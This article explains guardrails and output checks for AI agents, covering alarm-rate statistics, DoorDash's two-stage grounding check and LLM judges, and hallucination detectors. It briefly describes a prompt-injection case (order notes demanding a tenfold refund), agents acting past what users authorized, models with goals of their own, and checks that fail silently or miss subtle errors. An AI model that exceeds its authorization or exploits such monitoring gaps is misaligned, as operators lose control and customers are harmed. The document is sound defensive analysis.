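# Guardrail events and real-time output checks in high-risk AI agents

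## Guardrails, trigger events and the arithmetic of alarms

An AI agent is software that produces text and takes actions through other programs, with a language model choosing the steps. Companies use agents to settle customer complaints, phone patients, and write and run code. Because the model can choose badly, operators place automatic checks, called guardrails, between the agent and whatever it can affect. A guardrail works outside the agent's own reasoning and can allow, change, block or escalate an input, output or action. A trigger event is any recorded occasion when a guardrail does something other than let the agent continue.

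The immediate purpose of a guardrail is to stop a bad action before it does damage. Over weeks or months, the trigger events also form a record that managers, clinicians or regulators may consult when deciding whether to continue, change, expand or stop a deployment. This record needs careful interpretation because the number of trigger events depends on the checks, the users and the rules as well as the agent's conduct. When failures are rare, the agent's conduct affects the number surprisingly little.

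### A refund from request to reply

For example, a customer of an online shop writes that a $48 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent can use programs that look up orders, issue refunds and send messages, and each request to one of them is a tool call. The customer's message first passes an input check, which might look for abuse or for text meant to make the agent act against the shop's interests. The agent then requests the order record. Another check can scan the record before the model reads it, since outsiders sometimes plant instructions in material that an agent will retrieve (an attack called prompt injection). Next, the agent proposes a refund of $480. A check on the tool call compares this amount with the order and stops the payment because it exceeds the price, which is a trigger event. The agent tries again with $48, the payment goes through, and the agent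 drafts a reply promising the money within two days.

The shop's written policy gives ten days. The reply is wrong, though nothing in it is offensive or forbidden. An output-quality check is meant to find such errors by testing whether an answer is correct, supported and fit for its purpose. A grounding check, the kind that would help here, compares an answer with the documents it should be based on. An output-quality check acts as a guardrail if its result can hold back or change the reply. A check that only records its result in a report would still let the wrong date reach the customer.

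The refund passed four points where a check can run: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft lists the same four in the documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents. Products differ in what a check can do when it finds a problem. *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes the toolkit of the software firm Pydantic, in which a guardrail can allow, block, redact or retry, and can hold a tool call for approval. For plain models, Foundry lets operators choose between annotating a risk, which only records it, and also blocking it. For agents, whose guardrails are still in preview, it offers only blocking, so an operator who wanted to try a new check in shadow mode (recording its verdicts on live traffic without enforcing them) would need another way to do so.

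Escalation means handing a case from the agent to a human. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, illustrates it with a support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model requests the tool, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. A person approves or rejects the request, immediately or later, and the same run resumes from its saved state.

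The timing of a check matters as much as its position. A synchronous check finishes before the output or action takes effect, so it can prevent harm but adds a delay. An asynchronous check runs afterwards, so it may prompt an apology or a correction, but the $480 has already gone. A typical example is a nightly review of transcripts by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Running a check in parallel with the agent falls between the two. OpenAI lets developers do this with input guardrails to save time, but the agent may have started work on a request before the check rejects it. OpenAI's guide recommends a blocking check when starting the agent is itself expensive or risky.

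Coverage, the share of an agent's actions that pass through a check, is easy to overestimate. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, so an agent in the middle could issue a refund that neither kind inspects. Tool guardrails close this gap for the tools that have them, because they run every time the tool is called, according to OpenAI's reference pages. A check can also fail silently. In a separate OpenAI guardrails library, a guardrail that cannot run, for example because its configuration names an invalid model, by default returns the same "not triggered" value as one that ran and found nothing, so a log with no alarms could come from a well-behaved agent or a broken check. OpenAI offers a strict mode that raises an error instead.

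### What makes a deployment high-risk

Monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, so few operators will want the most intensive monitoring everywhere. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* in September 2025. The report proposes three factors for deciding where real-time checks matter most.

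The factors are stakes, reversibility and what the report calls affordances. Stakes are the seriousness of the consequences if the agent fails. They are high where an agent reads sensitive personal or financial data, creates legal liability through what it writes, or works in matters of health and safety, and low where it schedules meetings or summarizes text. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the agent's action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment counts as reversible. Affordances are the autonomy and tools that the agent's design gives it. An agent that picks and chains tools, plans at length and keeps a memory across sessions has more affordances than one with a fixed workflow, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade.

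The refund agent rates high on stakes and irreversibility even though the sums are small, because it handles financial data and sends money and messages that the shop cannot recall. It rates modestly on affordances because its tools are fixed. If the shop gave it a lasting memory, a wrong entry on Monday could lead to a refund on Friday that looks normal in isolation, and a check on Friday's tool call alone would miss the cause. Partnership on AI similarly concludes that operators should layer checks before, during and across steps. Its framework ranks deployments by judgement and gives no failure rates for the categories. Legal definitions of "high-risk" use different criteria, often the field of use.

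### One trigger, several possible causes

The shop's refund check can fire when the agent has done nothing wrong, and when the agent has done something wrong, the cause can vary. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the guardrail on its coding agent, distinguishes four causes: overeager behaviour (the agent pursues the user's goal past what the user authorized), honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, prompt injection, and a model with goals of its own. The guardrail blocks the action in each case, but the remedy for a careless agent is different from the remedy for a planted instruction.

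| Possible cause | In the refund example | Record that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action | The agent proposes $480 for a $48 kettle | The proposed tool call with its amounts, the order data the agent had read, a reviewer's verdict |
| False alarm | The refund rightly includes $6 of return postage, which the check ignores | The same, plus the rule that fired and the reason or score it returned |
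| Unusual user | A school returns 200 kettles in one day | The customer's history and the whole conversation |
| Outside attack | Text in the order notes orders a tenfold refund | Tool results exactly as the agent received them, with their origin |
| Changed rule | The shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds overnight | The version and date of every rule and threshold |
| Changed model | The supplier replaces the model in the agent or in the check | Version numbers for both models and their prompts |

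These causes can overlap, since a new model may act worse while the check also misreads its style. A transcript of the final replies would confirm or rule out almost none of them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, notes that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls were justified or at which step a failure began. The traces it describes include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory operations and messages between agents. The survey also found little reporting of tamper-evident logs, which matters when a record is used as evidence in a dispute and the operator who keeps it is a party.

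The record should also include the state that the check received. Under Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, the host program passes each check a snapshot of the session information its rule requires, such as earlier tool calls, approvals and the user's history. An operator who stores these snapshots can run the old and new versions of a check on the same cases. Different verdicts show that the check has changed. If the verdicts match but alarms have increased, the cause is the traffic or the agent.

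Pinterest uses a comparable procedure when it measures what share of the views on its platform go to content that breaks its policies. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), when the estimate rises suddenly, the system labels the same sampled items again, and policy experts examine the items with the most influence on the estimate before anyone accepts the rise as genuine. The system also keeps the policy, prompt and model versions of every daily run, so staff can recompute past days if the labelling model turns out to be at fault.

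Configuration changes are easy to overlook because they can leave the agent itself unchanged. In Foundry, an agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model, and assigning a guardrail to the agent later completely overrides the inherited one. A narrower replacement would produce fewer trigger events even though the agent behaved the same.

Reports of trigger events also need to state the unit of counting. When Claude Code's guardrail denies an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another route. The system stops and turns to the human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. One misguided aim can therefore produce several trigger events, and a log that does not link them by session will overstate the number of separate problems.

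### The alarm rate

Four quantities describe how a check performs over many actions. Prevalence is the share of all actions that are truly bad, flagged or not. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad actions that the check catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be truly bad actions. The first three determine how often the check fires:

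alarm rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and the check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It catches 90 of the bad actions and also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Of the roughly 5,090 alarms, less than 2% are for bad actions.

| Case | Bad actions | False-alarm rate | True alarms | All alarms | Change in alarms |
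|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5% | 90 | about 5,090 | – |
| Agent twice as bad | 200 | 0.5% | 180 | about 5,180 | +1.8% |
| Check slightly more jumpy | 100 | 0.6% | 90 | about 6,090 | +20% |

If the agent becomes twice as dangerous, alarms rise by 90, or under 2%. Chance alone would move a count of this size by about 70 from one period to the next, so the increase would hardly stand out. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate, which might result from rewording the rule or a seasonal change in customers, would add about 1,000 alarms. Anyone who judged the agent by the total number of alarms would therefore react to this harmless change but miss the doubling in danger.

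These invented figures are close to measured ones. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' coding agents, Anthropic found a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. On 52 real cases of overeager action, the guardrail missed 17%, a sensitivity of 83%. Anthropic's results also show that the design of a check strongly affects the number of alarms. A fast first filter, used alone, wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Having a model reason about whatever the filter flagged cut false alarms about twentyfold, to 0.4%, and raised the miss rate to 17%, even though the agents' actions were the same.

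The formula also helps in assessing claims based on raw counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a denial by the guardrail, and presents this as evidence that the guardrail is useful. It may be, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call and independent false alarms, a session of 26 acceptable calls already has a 10% chance of at least one denial. Readers can't tell useful blocks from needless ones without the length of the sessions and a human verdict on the denials.

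### From alarms back to bad actions

An operator usually knows the alarm rate and would like to know the prevalence. Rearranging the formula gives it:

prevalence = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the worked example's alarm rate of 0.50895%, it gives a bad-action rate of 0.01%, which matches the 100 bad actions assumed at the start.

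The correction works well when bad cases are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on "skills" for AI agents, used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of them. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, both measured on 200 skills. The corrected estimate was 26.5%, close to the original figure because the false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out.

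The estimate becomes unreliable when failures are rare, because the numerator is then the difference between two almost equal numbers. Suppose the shop estimated its false-alarm rate of 0.5% from 10,000 acceptable actions, 50 of which the check flagged. The 95% margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points either way. The formula gives about 1,660 bad actions at the low end of that range and a negative number at the high end. To know the rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the shop would have to label nearly two million acceptable actions, about twice the traffic it wants to assess, and the estimated number of bad actions would still range from zero to about 210.

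Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less here. Anthropic reports that its guardrail caught 83% of the overeager actions, 89% of dangerous commands that researchers planted in a study, and 93% of synthetic attacks, with some changes to the guardrail between measurements. Sensitivity evidently depends on which bad actions one tests. But in the worked example, raising the assumed sensitivity from 83% to 93% lowers the estimate only from about 108 bad actions to 97. Dobi and colleagues find more generally that when violations are rare, the false-alarm rate accounts for most of the error. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all positives false.

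Epidemiologists know this difficulty well. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, complain that the estimator often gives negative prevalences and that its usual form treats uncertain error rates as exactly known.

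The denominator, sensitivity minus false-alarm rate, can also cause problems. It approaches zero when a check flags bad actions hardly more often than acceptable ones, and the estimate then becomes very unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points this out for LLM judges. It also notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model assumes that those rates stay the same. An operator who upgrades the agent and keeps last year's error rates makes that assumption, usually without testing it.

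*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests of an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The formula cannot correct for these misses, because with an alarm rate of zero it can only return zero or less. The gate missed the defects because it failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed assertion. In a set of 220 conversations, an LLM judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected the judge to the gate. In an earlier set the gate fired 121 times, each time because the agent had not responded. The exact numbers may not carry over to live customers, since Zhang, Wang and Lei work for the vendor, a program generated the conversations with a bias towards difficult ones,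 and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. These limitations do not affect the finding that the judge was not connected to the gate.

### Sampling what the check let through

If the false-alarm rate is uncertain, the shop's staff can review all 5,090 alarms instead of estimating it. If they confirm 90 bad actions, the total number of bad actions is 90 divided by the sensitivity. That is 100 if the sensitivity is 90% and 450 if it is 20%. Reviewing the alarms cannot show which total is right, because the missed actions raised no alarm. To find out, someone has to examine a random sample of the cases without alarms.

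This takes a lot of work when failures are very rare. In the worked example, about 995,000 actions went unflagged, and 10 of them were bad. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of them at random will almost certainly find no bad ones. A standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) then gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% are bad, which could still be about 3,000 actions. Lowering that limit to about 100 takes a sample of 30,000 with no bad actions. When failures are frequent, little checking is needed, and a day spent reading transcripts would have exposed the coffee agent's gate.

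Pinterest reduces the labour by sampling unevenly. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models, and every item has at least a small chance. To correct for the uneven sampling, Pinterest weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection when calculating the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. The shop could weight its sampling by refund size in the same way. It must not sample only above some risk threshold, because staff would then never see failures that the score does not recognize, however many cases they reviewed.

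Some operators instead report concordance, the rate at which human reviewers agree with the agent's decisions. Measured over all actions, concordance can make an agent look safer than it is. An agent with 100 bad actions in a million would reach 99.99% with perfect reviewers. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that two annotators who independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations agreed on 72 of them. One annotator marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked 9. Seven of the eight disagreements were over real defects that one annotator had missed.

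## DoorDash's support chatbot: checking answers before they are sent

In the tests of the coffee-ordering agent, an LLM judge noted suspected faults, but no guardrail acted on them. DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, runs a support chatbot for Dashers, the independent contractors who deliver the orders. In this chatbot, a language model can hold back a doubtful reply before anyone reads it, and a separate LLM judge grades conversations afterwards to guide repairs. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the design as of September 2024 in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*.

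### From question to checked reply

The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. A Dasher's problem often emerges over several messages, so the system first summarizes the conversation. It then searches for similar past cases that a help article resolved and adds those articles to the prompt. Even with the right article, the model may repeat outdated or false statements about DoorDash from its training data, including some from forums such as Reddit and Quora. Such a reply sounds natural, so the Dasher may not notice the error.

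The draft therefore goes through a grounding check with two stages. The first is a cheap test of semantic similarity, meaning closeness in meaning, between the reply and the article. Jia and colleagues do not name the measure they use, but the usual one relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates, and its training places passages with related meanings close together. Programs commonly compare two passages *a* and *b* by the angle between their lists:

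cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DoorDash's check slides a window along the article and compares the reply with one segment at a time, so a reply that draws on a single paragraph can score well even when the article is long.

If the reply closely matches a segment, it passes. Otherwise, a language model uses the articles and the conversation history to assess whether the reply is grounded, coherent with the conversation and compliant with company policy. The model can also give a reason for its assessment, which helps developers with debugging. When it rejects a reply, the system can draft and check another, which adds to the wait, or pass the Dasher to a human agent. Since problematic replies are fairly rare, Jia and colleagues consider handing these cases to humans a good way to protect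 quality while keeping most of the automation.

DoorDash had first tried a single, more sophisticated guardrail model. It slowed replies and used so many tokens (the word fragments that language model suppliers bill by) that the company judged it too expensive.

### What the cheap stage saves and what it lets through

With two stages, the average delay is the similarity check's delay plus the evaluator's delay multiplied by the share of replies that reach it. The average cost is calculated the same way. As an invented example, suppose the similarity check takes 0.1 seconds and costs $0.0001, while the evaluator takes 2 seconds and costs $0.01. The chatbot drafts 10,000 replies, 100 of them wrong, and the evaluator detects 90% of the wrong replies that reach it.

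| Design (invented figures) | Replies reaching the evaluator | Average delay | Total cost | Wrong replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator on every reply | 10,000 | 2.0 s | $100 | 90 |
| Similarity check flags 10% of replies, including 60 wrong ones | 1,000 | 0.3 s | $11 | 54 |
| Similarity check flags 50% of replies, including 90 wrong ones | 5,000 | 1.1 s | $51 | 81 |

Flagging 10% of replies cuts the cost by 89% and the average delay by 85%, although one Dasher in ten still waits 2.1 seconds. However, 46 wrong replies are still sent, and a better evaluator could not stop 40 of them because they never reach it. The overall sensitivity is the similarity check's sensitivity multiplied by the evaluator's sensitivity on the replies it receives (here 60% × 90% = 54%), so it can never exceed the similarity check's sensitivity. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrong replies but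 lose much of the saving.

DoorDash has published figures for a different two-stage check, which screens messages between Dashers and customers for abuse. According to Pereira (2025), a small internal model in *SafeChat* handles 99.8% of messages alone, mostly in under 300 milliseconds, and the few it flags can take up to three seconds. An earlier version began with an extremely strict filter, which still cleared about 90% of messages. Clearing as many support answers at the first stage would be hard to do safely, because abusive messages are rare and usually contain recognizable language, whereas a wrong answer can use almost the same words as a right one.

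### Similar to the article, and false

In an invented example, a help article reads, "If the customer does not answer, you must wait five minutes before leaving. You will still receive full pay." The chatbot drafts a reply with the same text, except that it replaces "must wait" with "do not have to wait." A similarity check would probably pass the reply because it shares the article's topic and nearly all its wording. The Dasher might then leave at once and lose the pay.

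*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) measured this weakness. Nine embedding models compared a sentence saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity with its negation. They gave the pair similarities of 0.93 to 0.97, and eight of the nine rated the negation closer to the original than a good paraphrase. Over a larger set, the models preferred the paraphrase in 77% of cases when human raters had judged it nearly equivalent to the original. When the two were only roughly equivalent, the models preferred the negation about half the time. Similarity scales also vary by model. Some models gave scores above 0.6 even to sentences on different topics, so a threshold chosen for one model may be useless for another.

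Negation is only one way to contradict a source. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested similarity-based detectors on several types of false answers, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of them. When the false answers were made by swapping answers between questions, the detectors wrongly flagged none of the faithful ones. On 300 outputs from six language models, with errors marked by human annotators, they flagged 88% of the faithful answers. On a set with subtle errors by ChatGPT, they flagged all the faithful ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the faithful answers in the ChatGPT set but caught just 67% of the false ones. Newer judges may well do better.

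DoorDash's guardrail is meant mainly to catch replies that are unrelated or only partly related to the articles. These resemble the swapped answers, so a similarity check suits them. Based on Sinha's figures, catching subtle misstatements as well would require a threshold that sends nearly every reply to the evaluator, so the similarity check would save almost no evaluator calls. Both stages use only the finished text, unlike experimental detectors that use signals from inside the model.

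### Grading conversations afterwards

DoorDash staff read thousands of chatbot transcripts to find out what engineers needed to repair, because they couldn't learn this from Dashers' feedback, the share of chats that needed a human or the speed of deliveries. They sorted the problems into five aspects: retrieval of the right article, accuracy of the answer, grammar and language, fit with the conversation, and relevance to the request. An LLM judge answers open-ended questions about each aspect, and the team summarizes the answers into common issues. Frequent issues become fixed prompts or rules for continuous monitoring. A human team also reviews a random subset of transcripts and compares its verdicts with the automatic ones.

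Calibrating a judge means adjusting it until its verdicts match those of human graders closely enough. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes DoorDash's later procedure. Staff collect conversations, label each one pass or fail, and then run the judge on them. They calculate its precision and recall (also called sensitivity), read its reasons where it disagrees with the human label, revise its prompt, and repeat until both numbers exceed a chosen threshold. Each judge answers one narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot followed a given policy. Warne and colleagues argue that checking one behaviour is easier than running a whole support conversation, so a language model can be a reliable judge even where it is an unreliable agent.

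The procedure has no step for testing the finished prompt on conversations that were not used to revise it, so the measured agreement will tend to be too high. As with guardrail alarms, a judge's precision also drops when failures are rarer. A judge with 95% precision on a sample in which half the conversations are bad would have about 16% precision in live traffic where 1% are bad.

The human labels can be wrong too. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Miao and Song, 2026) describes an audit of DoorDash's restaurant search in which staff from several departments re-examined 35 ratings and found 19 of the human ones incorrect. DoorDash doesn't say how it chose the 35, so the share may not hold for its labels as a whole. Much of the disagreement came from vague criteria, such as asking raters how relevant a restaurant was to "healthy cheap tacos" without defining healthy or cheap. The team split the question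 into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the restaurant sold any item under $12, and calibrated the LLM judge against labels that staff had agreed on together. The judge still made errors, such as rejecting restaurants rated 4.69 for searches that required 4.7, although the app displays 4.69 as 4.7.

### From findings to repairs

In the 2024 system, staff rewrote misleading help articles in response to the judge's findings, and human support agents reviewed replies as subject experts. Engineers improved retrieval, split long prompts into smaller ones and replaced prohibitions with descriptions of what the model should do. Any change to a prompt triggers predefined tests, and a prompt that fails cannot go live. Newly found problems are added to the tests, so a fixed problem should not return unnoticed.

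Escalations to human agents provide another record. *A scalable LLM approach to enhancing chatbot knowledge with user-generated content* (Luo, Jia and Xie, 2025) describes how DoorDash groups escalated chats by the similarity of their summaries. A language model drafts new help articles from the agents' solutions, and content specialists review the drafts. In an A/B test, which gave only some users the new version, the escalation rate in the high-traffic groups was 43% with the new articles and 78% without them. Fewer escalations can mean that more Dashers got a good answer, but confident wrong answers could also lower the rate.

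The new articles also changed what the grounding check compares replies with. In the test group, about three-quarters of retrievals returned only new articles. If a reviewer misses an error in one of them, a reply that repeats the error is still well grounded, so neither stage of the guardrail has a basis for flagging it.

DoorDash used judge scores to decide whether to change the model behind its newer shopping assistant. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) reports that scores fell sharply in simulated sessions when engineers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The failures came largely from prompts and tool formats tuned to the old model. After engineers fixed these, the scores recovered and DoorDash switched models, which cut response times by 35%. The same judge grades 2,000 live sessions a day, but the paper adds that a meaningful share of the failures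 it flags are false alarms or result from gaps in the record it reads.

### Two reductions of 90%

In 2024 DoorDash reported, based on its own figures, that the guardrail had reduced hallucinations (replies the articles do not support) by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. Jia and colleagues give no starting rate, number of conversations, period or method of counting, so the 90% could be a fall from 10% of replies to 1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%. They also do not report how many good replies the guardrail rejected or how many Dashers it sent to human agents.

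The design is another reason to be cautious about the 90% figure. If only replies that fail the similarity check reach the evaluator, that check must have flagged at least 90% of hallucinations to achieve the reduction. This is plausible if most hallucinations strayed from the article's subject. The count may also have missed replies that stayed close to the article but contradicted it, especially if a similar automatic check did the counting.

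DoorDash's second 90% reduction came from changing what the chatbot read before writing, whereas the guardrail had filtered finished replies. By January 2026 its engineers were testing support chatbots on simulated customers, played by a language model that works from real transcripts and responds to what the chatbot says. Simulated tools return order details and refund decisions, so a test can cover fraud or an expensive refund without touching a real account. Engineers had noticed that the chatbot misread fields and suggested non-existent policies when its prompt contained too many raw records. They added a layer that condenses the records into a structured summary, and tried dozens of versions. Warne and colleagues report 90% fewer hallucinations in simulation and say the result carried over to live traffic, but they give no figure for live traffic. The two reductions can't be multiplied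 to get 99%, because they come from different versions of the system and different measurements.

Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, offer some evidence that the simulations are realistic. The chatbot escalated 46% of 302 simulated conversations and 44% of 175 live ones. With samples of this size, the true escalation rate in simulation could be anywhere from about 7 points below the live rate to 11 points above it, and even equal escalation rates would not establish equal error rates. Warne and colleagues mention a pass rate of 99.9% as a possible condition for release. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. They report running more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes, and at that speed the test would take no more than about 75 minutes.

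Gong and Bamba print in full a simulated conversation with an error that a grounding check would miss. The customer asks for an $18 refund to the original payment method. The chatbot calls a tool, reports that it has applied $18 in DoorDash credits instead, and then says it cannot reverse this. The chatbot took the wrong action but appears to have reported it accurately. To catch the error in time, a check would have to compare the tool call with the customer's request before the tool ran.

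### Independent evidence on LLM judges

Outside DoorDash, researchers find that how well LLM judges agree with humans depends heavily on the task. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of agents that respond to computer break-ins, a security expert and LLM judges graded the same work against detailed criteria and reached a weighted kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted form counts near misses as partial agreement. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of whether passages from human-rights cases adequately explained a predicted outcome, LLM judges at best reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 with a legal expert. That estimate is unreliable because it rests on only 30 documents. The *SecRespond* result supports DoorDash's preference for explicit, narrow criteria, though the two fields differ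 in many other ways.

Repeating a judgement doesn't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict 86% of the time when repeated, while different judges agreed with one another only 76% of the time, so the choice of judge can matter more than one judge's random variation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 models and 541,000 judgements, and finds that highly repeatable judges often strongly favour an answer because of its position in a pair. DoorDash's pass-or-fail grading of single conversations avoids that bias. The study also found that judges' old tendency to reward long answers had almost disappeared, so earlier measurements of a judge's faults may no longer apply.

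### If the advice were medical or financial

In a high-risk agent, the same design would need a different first stage. A similarity check might still reject off-topic replies, but passing it should not be enough for a reply to be sent. A reply about a medicine or a loan would need a check of each factual claim, including doses, amounts, exceptions and negations. DoorDash's objection on cost would carry less weight there, given the possible harm. The check would also have to look for omissions, since a reply can match the article in everything it says and still leave out a warning.

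Grounding would not be enough either. A reply that repeats an article's correct adult dose of a painkiller will pass even if the question was about a child. The check needs the patient's age, conditions and other medicines, or in finance the customer's debts, income and tax position. It also has to confirm that the article is current. Qualified staff would have to approve the articles, including any that a model drafted from old conversations.

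Calibration would need several specialists to label cases independently and settle their disagreements. It would also need separate results for the most dangerous errors. Good results elsewhere are a poor substitute for this work. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

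Handing a case to a human protects the user only if a qualified person is available in time, so a user with an urgent symptom cannot wait in an ordinary support queue. When the judge finds a wrong delivery instruction overnight, staff can correct the article for the next Dasher, but a wrong dose also requires someone to contact the patient who received it.

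## Experiments in detecting false statements as they are generated

DoorDash's guardrail compares each reply with a help article. Often no relevant document exists, for instance when a patient asks about a drug that the operator's material does not cover, so a grounding check cannot catch a false answer. Researchers have tried asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers differ. They have also trained small classifiers on the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. These classifiers are fast enough to score every word, but they still miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

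### Asking the same question ten times

The best-known measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The question was identical each time, and the answers differed only because the model chose its words partly at random. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

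Their method samples ten answers and sorts them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

with the sum running over all groups. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and performs about equally well.

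| Ten answers split as | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 8–1–1 | 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.64 |
| 4–3–3 | 0.4 × 0.916 + 2 × 0.3 × 1.204 | 1.09 |
| All different | 10 × 0.1 × 2.303 | 2.30 |

With a threshold of 0.9, a system would answer after the 8–1–1 split and decline after the 4–3–3 split. The score measures only disagreement, so the eight matching answers could still be wrong. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave the full launch date of a television service and others gave only the year, it counted them as disagreeing.

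Researchers usually measure the performance of such detectors by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets.

Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer. Running them in parallel saves time but no money, and grouping the answers takes up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions. Long replies multiply the work, which makes the method too slow for text that appears word by word. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to every question.

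### Reading the model's activations

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

*h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is the function that maps the total into that range. The model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that its probes take 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for generating the answer.

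Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. They collected long answers to thousands of questions in fields such as law, medicine and history. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. They studied two Llama models in depth and checked the main results on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B.

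It also tested a stronger kind of probe, which adds small trainable adjustments (LoRA adapters) to the model's layers. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The percentages are the share of false items caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
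| Trivia questions | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

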